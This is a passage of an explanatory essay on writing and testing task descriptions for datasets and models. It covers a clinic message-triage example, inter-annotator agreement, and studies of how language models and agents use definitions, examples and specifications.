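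Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure. About a third (35.2%) compared their results with those on other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is one way to check whether a score reflects more than the details of one dataset.

The figures on definitions are uncertain. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed only 53.7% of the time on whether a paper contained a definition, and 48.8% of the time on whether the definition was contested. They evidently had different ideas of what counts as defining something, so the true share could be well above or below 78.2%.

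A clear definition also doesn't prevent people from claiming too much. The GSM8K paper describes its school mathematics problems as useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider the dataset a generally valid measure of how well models solve such problems, but they are more cautious about claims that it measures logical reasoning. A model may reason soundly and still get a problem wrong because it misread the story or made an arithmetic error. Bean and colleagues suggest measuring how much each skill contributes, and having a program calculate the answer from the model's written expression so that arithmetic errors don't count as failures of reasoning.

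## How to check a task description before collecting data

Many of the faults in earlier sections came to light only after researchers had paid for thousands of labels. Developers can find some of these faults much earlier, with a page of text and a few hours of other people's time. The check has six steps:

1. State the inputs, the outputs, the judge and the exclusions.
2. Invent borderline cases and have independent readers decide them from the text alone.
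3. Ask whether an expert could answer from the input only.
4. List rival mappings and check that the planned sample would tell them apart from the intended one.
5. Score imaginary systems on the metric.
6. Write down which result would show the description to be wrong.

Most of these steps are based on methods already used in fields such as clinical trials and educational testing. To illustrate all six, suppose a clinic receives about 1,000 messages a week through its website and wants software to "flag patient messages that need a reply the same day".

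### Step 1: State the task

The clinic's one-line description leaves a lot open. A patient may "need" a reply because waiting could be dangerous, because the clinic has promised one, or because they are frightened. "The same day" means little for a message that arrives at 11 p.m. Even "reply" is unclear, since the website already sends an automatic thank-you note. A fuller version might be:

- **Input:** the text of one message and the time it arrived.
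- **Output:** "yes" or "no".
- **Condition for "yes":** the patient's health could suffer if no nurse or doctor replies by the end of the day, or by noon the next day if the message arrives in the evening.
- **Judge:** an experienced triage nurse, whose job is to decide how soon patients need care.
- **Exclusions:** messages that are not in English, and messages that contain only a photograph.

When people can't agree on a definition, Bean and colleagues suggest specifying what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. The clinic could add that a patient's annoyance is not enough for a "yes".

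The developers also need to know what will happen after the software flags a message. Liu and colleagues argue that a prediction model changes how an organisation works, so its developers should plan for the decisions it will influence. In a large pilot study they cite, caseworkers largely ignored software that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. Developers should compare using the model with what the organisation would do without it. At this clinic, a receptionist reads the messages in order and passes on any that look worrying. With the software, each week a nurse would have time to read 150 flagged messages before the others.

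Clinical trials have the most developed form of this step. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), a guideline from ICH, the international council that harmonises technical requirements for medicines, tells researchers to define an *estimand* before they design a trial. This is a precise description of the treatment effect they want to estimate. It specifies the treatments, the patients, the variable to measure for each patient, and the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in averages. It also has to cover *intercurrent events*, events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means or prevent it, such as a patient taking another medicine or dying.

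Suppose that average pain falls by 30 points with a new drug and by 25 with a placebo, but half of the placebo group also took a strong painkiller. The drug is better by 5 points when patients start on each treatment and take whatever else they need. The difference would probably be larger if no other painkiller had been available, but the trial did not measure that directly. ICH calls the approaches that estimate these two differences the *treatment policy* and *hypothetical* strategies. Researchers have to choose between them in advance because the choice affects which data they need. To estimate the first difference, they must keep measuring patients who have taken the painkiller.

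The clinic has intercurrent events too. A patient might write about a swollen leg in the morning, phone at noon and see a doctor at two, so by evening the message no longer needs a reply. If the clinic wants software that sorts messages as they arrive, the nurse should judge this one as if the patient were not going to phone. The task description should state this rule, which is called a hypothetical strategy. Otherwise annotators will differ on whether to take later events into account.

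ICH asks researchers to start from the clinical question and not let the choice of data or analysis determine the estimand. But if no trial could give a reliable estimate, they must consider a different estimand, design or method. The clinic may likewise have to revise its description several times.

### Step 2: Try it on borderline cases

Typical messages are of little use for testing the description, since everyone agrees that a patient who can't breathe needs a quick reply. The developers need messages that are close to the line, or that have features pointing both ways:

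- A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for tonight's headache.
- It is Friday afternoon, and a patient's blood pressure tablets will run out on Sunday.
- A patient writes "URGENT" above a request for a letter to a gym.
- A patient thanks the doctor at length and then mentions feeling faint since starting the new tablets.
- A baby had a high fever last night but seems fine this morning.

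The developers write 50 messages like these. Two nurses who had no part in writing the description then decide each case separately, using only the written text. Suppose their answers are as follows:

| | Nurse B: yes | Nurse B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurse A: yes** | 2 | 3 |
| **Nurse A: no** | 3 | 42 |

Each nurse said "yes" to 5 of the 50 messages, and they agreed on 44, so their raw agreement is 44/50 = 0.88. This sounds high, but two people who each said "yes" to a random tenth of the messages would also agree most of the time. They would both say "yes" to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the messages and both say "no" to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so agreement by chance would be 0.82. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

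κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

As with Fleiss' kappa, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows why the nurses' kappa is so low. The nurses flagged eight messages between them, but both flagged only two of those. If each nurse had flagged 25 messages and they had still agreed on 44, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.76.

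A kappa from 50 cases is only a rough guide. If the nurses had flagged three of the same messages instead of two, and each had still flagged five in total, kappa would have been 0.56. It also doesn't predict how well nurses would agree on ordinary messages, because the developers chose difficult ones.

Reading the six disagreements is more useful. Perhaps all three messages that only Nurse A flagged were about medicines running out, and Nurse A was thinking of the missed doses while Nurse B regarded prescriptions as office work. The developers could then add that a request for medicine counts if the patient will run out before the clinic can supply more and if missing doses would be dangerous. They should test the new wording on fresh cases with different nurses, since these two may remember what they disagreed about.

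### A competition between guidelines

In language technology, a *shared task* is usually a competition in which teams build systems for the same dataset. *A Shared Task for the Digital Humanities* (Gius, Reiter and Willand, 2019) describes one in which teams submitted annotation guidelines instead. The guidelines explained how to mark narrative levels in fiction, such as a story told by a character within another story. Eight teams took part, and their guidelines were between one and fifty pages long. Each guideline's authors, another team and a group of student assistants applied it to eight texts that the teams had not seen before submitting.

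The teams also rated how easy each other's guidelines would be to apply. These ratings were a poor guide to the measured agreement. The guideline with the highest agreement got a below-average rating for use by experts, although the teams thought it the easiest for non-experts. Gius and colleagues had expected some mismatch, but not such a large one. A guideline that described its categories without showing how to apply them had very low agreement. The mismatch between ratings and agreement is a reason for the clinic to have nurses use the description instead of asking them whether it is clear.

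Two nurses could agree on a meaning that the developers did not intend, and step 2 would miss this. Something similar may have happened with a guideline strongly influenced by linguistics. The students and the other team agreed with each other more than with the people who wrote it. Gius and colleagues suspect that both groups read it in terms of literary theory, which most of the other guidelines used. To catch such a misreading, the developers should write down their own answers to the 50 cases before the nurses start.

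A useless rule can also produce high agreement. "Flag every message that contains the word 'urgent'" would give a kappa of 1. Gius and colleagues guarded against this by scoring each guideline on its treatment of the theory and on how much the annotations would help someone study the texts, as well as on agreement. The winning guideline came second on theory and ease of application and first on usefulness. It had worked examples, diagrams and a step-by-step procedure.

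The agreement scores came from a small number of annotations by people with no systematic training, so the exact ranking may not mean much. *The FIGNEWS Shared Task on News Media Narratives* (2024) later reused the idea in a track for guidelines, and its checklist called for examples of common mistakes as well as correct answers.

### Step 3: Check what an expert can tell from the input

The invented messages contain everything the developers thought to put in them, but patients often leave things out. A patient might ask "Is it OK to stay on the higher dose?" without naming the medicine. The question may need an answer within hours if the medicine is insulin, but could wait a week if it is vitamin D. This step therefore needs a few real messages, but not a labelled dataset.

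A nurse reads 50 patient messages exactly as the software would receive them and answers "yes", "no" or "can't tell" for each. The nurse then reads the patients' medical records and answers again. Suppose the nurse first answered "can't tell" for 12 messages, and changed 5 of the other 38 answers after seeing the records. The 5 changed answers are more worrying than the 12, because an annotator without the records would have given the wrong label and had no reason to doubt it.

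The developers could add each patient's list of medicines to the input. They would have to check that the list is available when the message arrives, before a nurse has dealt with it. They could also let the software answer "can't tell" and pass those messages to a person. If they do neither, the missing information will limit the system's accuracy.

Giving the records only to the annotators would improve the labels, but it would not solve the problem, because the labels would depend on facts that the software does not receive. A model might then learn to guess from clues in the text that happen to correlate with those facts.

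A model may still succeed where the expert fails, as one did with the retina photographs. But the developers would then need another source of correct labels, because a nurse who can't determine the answer can't provide reliable ones.

### Step 4: Look for rules that would pass by accident

The developers then list other rules a model might learn instead of the intended one. For the clinic, these could include "contains the word 'urgent'", "was answered the same day in the past", "arrived before noon" and "comes from an elderly patient". For each rule, the developers estimate how many messages in the planned sample would get a different answer under that rule than under the description. If there are none, a test on that sample can't show whether a model has learned that rule or the intended one.

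Suppose the plan is to use 1,000 past messages, and a nurse judged that 100 of them needed a same-day reply. The word "urgent" appears in 40 messages, and 30 of those needed a same-day reply. A rule that flags every message containing "urgent" would flag 10 messages that it shouldn't and miss 70 that it should flag. It would differ from the nurse's judgement on 80 messages, which is plenty to tell the two apart.

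If the developers take the labels from the clinic's reply times, which are a proxy label, the past-reply rule matches all 1,000 labels and the sample can't expose it. The sample can expose the rule if nurses label the messages afresh. For example, the clinic might have answered 300 of the messages on the same day, often because they were easy, and these might have included 80 of the 100 that needed a same-day reply. The rule would then differ from the nurses' labels on 240 messages, made up of the 220 answered the same day unnecessarily and the 20 urgent ones left until later.

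Other rivals fail only on rare messages. Suppose one message in 500 describes a serious symptom apologetically, with a phrase like "sorry to bother you, it's probably nothing". A model that learned to treat apologetic messages as trivial would get these wrong. A random sample of 1,000 messages contains two of them on average, and has about a 13.5% chance (0.998^1000) of containing none. Finding 20 would take about 10,000 random messages. Searching for them, or asking nurses to write some, would take much less work. The developers should report results on these extra messages separately, because mixing them into the random sample would make such cases seem far more common than they are.

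Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied entirely on readily available data, and another 27% relied on it in part. They give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest. AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on the benchmark and still struggle with the same problems when the numbers are larger.

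This step resembles *evidence-centred design*, a method educational testers use to choose questions. They start with the claim they want to make about a student, work out what the student would have to do to support it, and write questions that give the student a chance to do that. *ECBD* (2024), by Yu Lu Liu, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, adapts the method for language-technology benchmarks. Designers using it describe and justify five sets of choices: the ability they want to measure, the individual test items, how they prepare a model for the test, which items go into the final benchmark, and how they turn answers into evidence.

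For the clinic, the claim might be that the software recognises medical urgency. Good evidence would be that it flags a calm message about a dangerous symptom but not an alarmed message about a letter for the gym. The test set would need both kinds of message to provide that evidence.

### Step 5: Score systems that don't exist

The developers can try out a metric before they have a model, by working out the scores of some simple imaginary systems. Here are four of them on the 1,000 messages, scored by whether each output exactly matches the stored "yes" or "no":

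| Imaginary system | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 90 | 0 | undefined |
| Always answers "yes" | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Answers "yes" if the message contains "urgent" | 92 | 30 | 75 |
| Always right, but answers "reply today" or "can wait" | 0 | 0 | undefined |

As with the cracked railway track, neither accuracy nor recall is a good metric on its own.

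The last row shows that exact matching can give a perfect system no credit. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some of their scores, and 40.7% used nothing else. The developers could have the scoring program accept a list of equivalent answers and then check by hand that it reads a sample of outputs correctly.

Step 1 suggests a better metric. The nurse can read 150 flagged messages out of 1,000, so the developers could measure the share of the 100 urgent messages that a system catches when it flags at most 150. The system that always answers "no" scores 0%, and the one that always answers "yes" exceeds the 150-flag limit. The "urgent" rule scores 30%, compared with an average of 15% for flagging 150 messages at random. The perfect system scores 100% once the scoring program accepts its wording.

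Imagining more systems may reveal further problems. One might catch 90 of the urgent messages but miss every possible stroke, while another catches 85 and misses only minor infections. The first system scores higher, but the clinic would surely want the second. In that case, the metric has to give more weight to severe cases, and the annotators have to record severity as well as "yes" or "no". Discovering this before annotation starts avoids having to relabel thousands of messages.

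Medical imaging has a formal version of this step. In *Metrics reloaded* (2024), Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues ask researchers to fill in a *problem fingerprint* before choosing a metric. The fingerprint is a structured list of properties that affect the choice, such as how rare a condition is, whether some errors are worse than others, and how small the structures in the image are. Researchers then use their answers to work through a series of decisions that lead to suitable metrics. A fingerprint for the clinic would record that one message in ten needs a same-day reply, that misses are worse than false alarms, and that the nurse can read only 150 flags.

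### Step 6: Decide what would count against the description

Developers usually decide in advance what score a system has to reach. They less often decide what would show that they had described the wrong task, so they may blame the system for any bad result. The clinic could write down three such results:

- Two new nurses apply the final text to 200 ordinary messages, and they agree on fewer than two-thirds of the messages that either of them flags. The wording is then still too vague.
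- During a trial month, the nurse on duty decides that more than a third of the correctly flagged messages could have waited. The condition for "yes" is then too broad.
- A doctor reviews patients who needed emergency care within two days of sending a message with the label "no". In more than one case a month, the doctor finds that the message should have had a same-day reply. The condition is then too narrow.

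The second and third results could occur even if the software matched every label, so a high score would not rule them out.

The exact thresholds are matters of judgement. They are best fixed early, because people are tempted to move them once they have seen the results. Some researchers argue that people can't settle their criteria until they have seen some outputs. The clinic can still change its criteria later, as long as it keeps the old version and records why it changed them.

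### Keeping a record

The answers to the six steps belong in a document that stays with the dataset. In *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), Ben Hutchinson and colleagues argue that developers should write such a document, a requirements specification, before they design or collect a dataset, as software engineers do for a program. The specification states which uses the dataset is and is not meant for. After collection, the developers test the dataset against the specification and report the results.

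Such a record helps people outside the project. Another hospital might want to use the clinic's dataset to decide which patients to call in for a check-up. The specification would show that the labels describe how soon a message needs a reply, not how ill the patient is.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will make part of this compulsory for developers of high-risk AI systems. It covers the data they use to train and test those systems. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, developers must formulate assumptions, particularly about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent", and identify gaps in the data. The datasets must also be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose.

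These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. There are now two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as choosing job applicants.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because they are part of products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

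The date for the clinic's software would depend on its exact purpose. Annex III includes systems for triage in emergency healthcare, and software that helps decide on treatment can count as a medical device. A tool that only sorts an inbox might not be high-risk.

The requirement to formulate assumptions is weaker than the six steps because it doesn't require anyone to test the assumptions. A developer could meet it by writing "we assume that past reply times show which messages were urgent", even though that assumption is false. The rules on relevance and gaps might still expose the error, but only if somebody compares the reply times with a nurse's judgement.

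### Evidence that such checks help

ICH's guideline and *Metrics reloaded* came from expert groups that worked towards a consensus, and the case for *ECBD* rests on analyses of existing benchmarks. None of the methods above rests on a direct test, which would compare datasets built for the same task by teams that used these checks and teams that didn't. Guidelines based on expert consensus can also be unclear. Six years after ICH adopted its guideline, *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025) compiled topics in the guideline that still need clarification.

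The closest evidence is about descriptions of research methods. *IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard much like step 2. It treats a description as not ready if two competent people could make materially different choices about the method and nothing shows which was intended. In one of its examples, the term "activated parameters" was ambiguous, so a reader could not work out how large a comparison model should be.

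They collected 163 real gaps from reproducibility reports and from questions programmers asked about published code. They also made 497 artificial gaps, each by changing one detail in a complete description. When they supplied the missing information, the share of descriptions that counted as ready rose from 14% to 98%. This shows that a single gap can keep an otherwise complete description from being ready. But the gaps were already known, and these figures measure readiness, not whether the resulting work was better.

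Finding the gaps was much harder for AI models than dealing with them. On the real cases, the best of 13 models scored 9.6% when it had to find the gap and classify it. Classification was part of the difficulty, since on a simpler measure the same model's accuracy at finding the gap rose from 16.0% to 40.5% when it no longer had to name the type. When the models were told what the gap was, the best score for asking a useful question about it was 80.6%. Newer models may do better, but at present a model's failure to find anything wrong is weak evidence that a description is clear. Having two people decide the same borderline cases is probably safer, because a gap can then show up as a disagreement even if neither of them noticed it.

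Better wording may also make labels more consistent. In a hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators with detailed guidelines agreed far more often than those with a short definition, though their labels could still be wrong.

Checking the description on paper will not reveal every problem. The ReImageNet team, for example, had to keep revising its guidelines after labelling began. The clinic should therefore have its nurses label perhaps 100 real messages as a trial, then revise the description once more before it pays for the remaining labels.

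## Describing a task to a model in words or by examples

The clinic could give its finished description to a language model with each new message and ask for a "yes" or "no", so it may not need to train a model on its labelled messages. It could also leave out the description and show the model a few messages that nurses have labelled. The text that a language model receives is its *prompt*, and a prompt can contain an intensional definition, an ostensive one, or both. Researchers can therefore compare the two kinds of definition as inputs to the same system.

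A correct answer doesn't show which part of the prompt the model used. Suppose a prompt for identifying protests contains the word "protest", a definition of it and some labelled examples. All three usually point to the same answer, so a model that ignored the definition could score just as well. To find out what a model relies on, researchers change one of the three and check whether the answers change with it.

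### Early models made little use of instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, gave models the entailment task using more than 30 prompt templates. Some templates contained the right question, such as "Can we infer that" followed by the second sentence. Others contained a wrong question, such as whether the text was sports news, or an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes between the two sentences. The models also received labelled examples, and they learned just as fast with the irrelevant remark as with the right question. This was true even of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

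Perhaps the examples made the instructions unnecessary. A person who had seen 32 labelled pairs could probably ignore an irrelevant instruction too. But even without examples, the smaller versions of T0, a model trained to follow instructions, did about as well with some misleading questions as with the right one. Only T0++, which had trained on the most datasets, performed significantly differently on every category of prompt, and it still did rather well with some of the bad prompts.

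In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) removed parts of the task definitions in a collection of several hundred tasks and retrained models on what was left. With full definitions, the largest model scored 53.6 on a measure of word overlap with the reference answers. Without the descriptions of the input it scored 51.6, and without the information about labels it scored 43.9, about the same as with no definition (44.3). With only a list of the task's category, domain and possible labels, it scored 53.2, almost as high as with the full text. The definitions seem to have helped mainly by specifying the possible answers. Every prompt also included two worked examples, which may have supplied much of the other information the models needed.

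### Codebooks and the ordinary meaning of a label

Political scientists who turn news reports into data write *codebooks*, which define each category and give rules for doubtful cases. A codebook for political violence in Pakistan, for instance, defines a riot as a violent clash between groups or a crowd that turns violent, with no state force on either side. A mob that beats up police officers therefore belongs under "violent political demonstration", although many people would call it a riot.

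Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested whether small open models follow such rules. In one test, they added a note saying that a category did not apply to any document that discussed an elephant, and added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. To pass, a model had to reject the category when both additions were present and answer correctly when only one or neither was. The models did poorly. They also did worse when the category names were replaced with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", which suggests that they had relied on the ordinary meaning of the names. In one experiment with the Pakistan codebook, a model given only a category's name and definition did better without the definition.

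A word's ordinary meaning often isn't the one a researcher needs. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) compares four real codebooks. One requires at least three participants and excludes violence by protesters, while another has no size limit and includes violent protests. The codebooks also treat strikes differently. Human annotators tend to ask about such cases during a pilot, which forces researchers to decide, whereas a language model will usually just return a label.

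A more accurate model doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 news articles describe peaceful protests and another 30 describe violent ones. A researcher who wants to count peaceful protests but only asks for "protests" will get 130 from a model that makes no mistakes, an estimate of 13% instead of 10%. Halterman and Keith make the same point with simulations and add that statistical corrections don't help if the human labels they use come from the same incomplete definition.

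### Do newer models follow definitions?

Definitions improve the answers of small open models when the category names are not enough. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, used a codebook with 15 categories of political action. Under its rules, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is a concession. Nobody could work out all of this from the category names. Across four models, the average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) rose from 0.457 with names alone to 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. When the models only had to tell conflict from cooperation, the score rose from 0.893 to 0.914. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the answers.

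A harsher test attaches each definition to the wrong name, for example by putting the definition of a riot under "assassination". A model that followed the definitions would then answer "assassination" for a riot. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran this test with three codebooks in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over ten rearrangements.

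| Codebook | Followed the new definition (%) | Kept the original label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8 | 55.8 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9 | 20.9 |
| Party manifestos | 3.2 | 30.3 |

(Most of the other answers were labels that fitted neither.)

A model ten times larger followed the new definitions more often, in 24.5% of cases, on the first two codebooks, but it still kept the original label about twice as often as it followed the new definition. Training on the original labels made models better at the original task but more likely to keep using the original names. It made one model follow the new definitions slightly more often on one codebook, but did not reliably help elsewhere.

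A person who found the definition of a riot under "assassination" might reasonably assume it was a mistake, though. Researchers are more likely to give a model one of several competing definitions of the same word, and models respond more to this kind of change. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave models definitions of toxic language from the wrong dataset. These changed the models' answers but didn't lower their reported confidence, so a user couldn't detect the wrong definition from the confidence scores. Correcting mistakes was harder, as definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts fixed only 34.8% of those that models made when given just the name of the task.

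Those experiments mostly used models from 2023 and 2024. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models, with tests of Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Each model labelled the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech, and, as a control, under paraphrases of a single definition. Changing the definition altered between 2.9% and 61.0% of the labels, depending on the model and concept, while paraphrasing altered between 1.4% and 22.2%. For every model and concept, changing the definition had at least 1.8 times the effect of paraphrasing it.

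So these models use the definition, at least partly. The 61% is misleading because it comes from a set of one-sentence claims that lacked the facts some definitions of fake news require, and Sonnet gave nearly every claim the same label under most of the prompts. The study also doesn't show that the models applied each definition correctly. If rewording a rule can change a fifth of the labels, researchers should test more than one wording before they trust the results.

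### When the examples contradict the definition

Mishra and colleagues also tested prompts in which the definitions and examples conflicted. For each text, they retrieved the most similar labelled texts from the training data and added them to the prompt. With the original definitions and labels, this raised Mistral's score on the Pakistan codebook from 0.548 to 0.774. However, a simple program that copied the most common label among the retrieved texts achieved most of that gain without a language model.

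They then gave every definition a new label but left the old labels on the examples. Mistral's average scores, measured against the new definitions, were between 0.021 and 0.025. When they relabelled the examples to match, the scores rose to between 0.485 and 0.704. The definitions were the same in both cases, so the rise came from relabelling the examples. A clinic that changed its rule on repeat prescriptions but left old examples in the prompt might keep getting answers that follow the old rule.

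Larger models can have a similar problem. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites Camassa and Shiller, who found that models can stop following an instruction after repeated examples that contradict it. Scores on standard capability tests poorly predicted which models would do this.

### Learning the rule from examples alone

Some tasks are described only by examples. In ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a grid before and after some change, and has to apply the same change to a new grid. If every input shows several shapes and every output keeps only the largest, the rule could be "keep the largest shape". But if the largest shape is always blue, "keep the blue shape" fits just as well. The puzzle's designer therefore picks pairs that exclude the likely rival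 rules, and relies on solvers to find the intended rule more natural than any others that still fit.

The choice of examples matters for language models too. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports an experiment in which models saw pairs, such as a company and a person, and had to complete a new pair. Some pairs could be ambiguous. A company paired with a founder who still runs it would fit both "founder" and "chief executive". Models were more accurate with examples that pointed to a single rule than with the same number of ambiguous ones, and the gap generally grew with more examples.

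A correct grid doesn't show that the solver found the intended rule. In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles, by asking models to state the rule as well as produce the output. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched human accuracy, but their stated rules relied on superficial patterns much more often than people's did. When they received images, their accuracy fell sharply, but they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overestimated the models' ability with text and underestimated it with images. The rule a model or a person states may not be the one they used. Models have improved a great deal on ARC since then, but higher scores don't show whether their rules have improved as well.

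Batzoglou (2026), in *INDUCTION*, makes the rule itself the answer. Each problem shows several small "worlds" of objects that have properties and stand in relations to each other, with some of the objects labelled as members of an unknown category. The model must return a single logical formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world. It is given an extension and has to find an intension. One of the harder formulas looks like this:

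∀y (R(x, y) → ∃z S(y, z))

An object x belongs to the category if every object that x is related to by R is related to something by S. A computer can check any answer exactly. In the main version of the task, Grok 4 solved 50.7% of 375 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 43.5%, while a specialised search program solved 65.9%. A common mistake was to replace a condition on all of an object's neighbours with a condition on one of them.

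Some of the formulas that fitted the labels were long lists of special cases. Batzoglou tested the successful formulas on new worlds. GPT-5.4's formulas matched 92.6% of these worlds when they were about as long as the original rule or shorter, but only 24.8% when they were longer. Shorter formulas also did better when different models had solved the same problem, so the difference arises not only because hard problems need long answers.

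Even a short formula that fits the examples can fail on new worlds. In another version of the task, the model also sees worlds whose labels the formula must fail to match. GPT-5.2 solved 82.5% of these problems, but even its short formulas matched only 7.2% of new worlds. Too many rules fit the examples, so a model that satisfied every example had usually found the wrong rule, which a one-sentence statement of the rule would have prevented.

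### What agents do when the description is incomplete

Written descriptions can also leave gaps. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks for agents. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four *harnesses* (the software that manages a model's tools and memory), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task without breaking any of the original constraints.

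| Version of the task | Finished (%) | Obeyed the constraints (%) | Succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

The agents broke rules that nobody had told them, so the zero in the last row shows how little an agent can be relied on to guess such rules, not that the agents were incompetent. Agents finished slightly more tasks without the constraints than with them, so a user who looked only at the finished work would see nothing wrong.

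The low scores for missing goals also need careful interpretation, because some agents sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted and nobody answered. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer by replacing each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent can tell when it lacks a goal but has much less reason to suspect an unstated prohibition, so whoever writes the description should put the prohibitions in first.

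### Writing tests from a specification

Programmers face a similar problem when a request describes only the normal case. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, give the example of a function that turns "a-b" into the list of whole numbers from a to b. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote careful code that rejected "5-1" with a clear error message but crashed on "1-2-3" with an obscure one.

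A common remedy is to have a model write tests for the code and then repair whatever fails. Haeri and Ghelichi wanted to know whether these tests work better if their author has a written specification. Models wrote 48 programs for eight small tasks, and 30 of the programs had bugs. The same model then wrote tests under different instructions:

| What the test writer received | Buggy programs caught (of 30) |
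|---|---|
| The short request | 0 |
| The request, with twice as many tests to write | 3 |
| The request, with advice to list the cases first | 2 |
| The request, with advice to test edge cases and invalid inputs | 18 |
| The request and the specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The request and the specification as a list of rules | 30 |

The content of the specification mattered much more than its format. On three trickier tasks, tests written with the advice about edge cases rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests based on the rules never did. One function converted positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names. Without the rules, the test writer tried zero and assumed that the program should report an error, but the reference program returned an empty string. Hidden tests in software benchmarks can also require behaviour that no one specified.

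A test writer who knows the rules unsurprisingly catches more violations of them, and Haeri and Ghelichi chose tasks with rules that the request left out. On eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the models made no errors, so the tests had no bugs to catch. But the result also held for rules the researchers hadn't made up. For six further tasks, they took the rules from published standards, such as the one for the check digit in a book's ISBN. Tests based on a specification caught every bug, while tests based on the request and the advice caught 32%.

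The specification helped only with what it covered. When the researchers deleted its rules about invalid inputs, the number of bugs caught fell from 30 to 6. The remaining tests were still accurate, but a programmer could not have told from them that rules were missing.

### Finding the gaps in a specification of behaviour

AI companies now write long specifications of how their assistants should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and use them in training. The task they describe is roughly "respond well to anything a person might ask", so no dataset could cover it and their principles are bound to conflict sometimes. For example, a shop owner might ask for help setting different prices in rich and poor districts. An assistant that should both serve the user's business and treat people fairly has to decide which matters more in this case.

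In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that each put two legitimate values in conflict. They gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and measured how much the answers differed in the values they favoured. The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 requests.

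The method is like giving borderline messages to two nurses, but with models as the independent readers. Models from different companies have trained on different specifications, so they may disagree even if each document is clear. The researchers therefore also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. Where the models disagreed strongly, they broke the specification much more often. In these cases, the researchers found principles that contradicted each other and principles that allowed several interpretations. The models that graded the answers agreed only moderately on whether an answer complied, which also suggests that some of the wording was unclear.

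Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a passage is clear, because models trained on much the same text may all misread it in the same way.

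## Arguments against defining the task first

Much of the progress in machine learning happened without careful task descriptions, and some people think that was the right approach. A few hold that a task is just the procedure for measuring success at it. Others point to the success of shared benchmarks, or argue that people can't say what they want from a system until they have seen its output.

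### The benchmark as the meaning of the task

The physicist Percy Bridgman made the classic version of the first argument in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Before Einstein, physicists thought they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time. Einstein asked how anyone would check, and found that whether two events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman concluded that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". The length of a table, for example, is the result of laying a ruler along it. Philosophers call this view *operationalism*.

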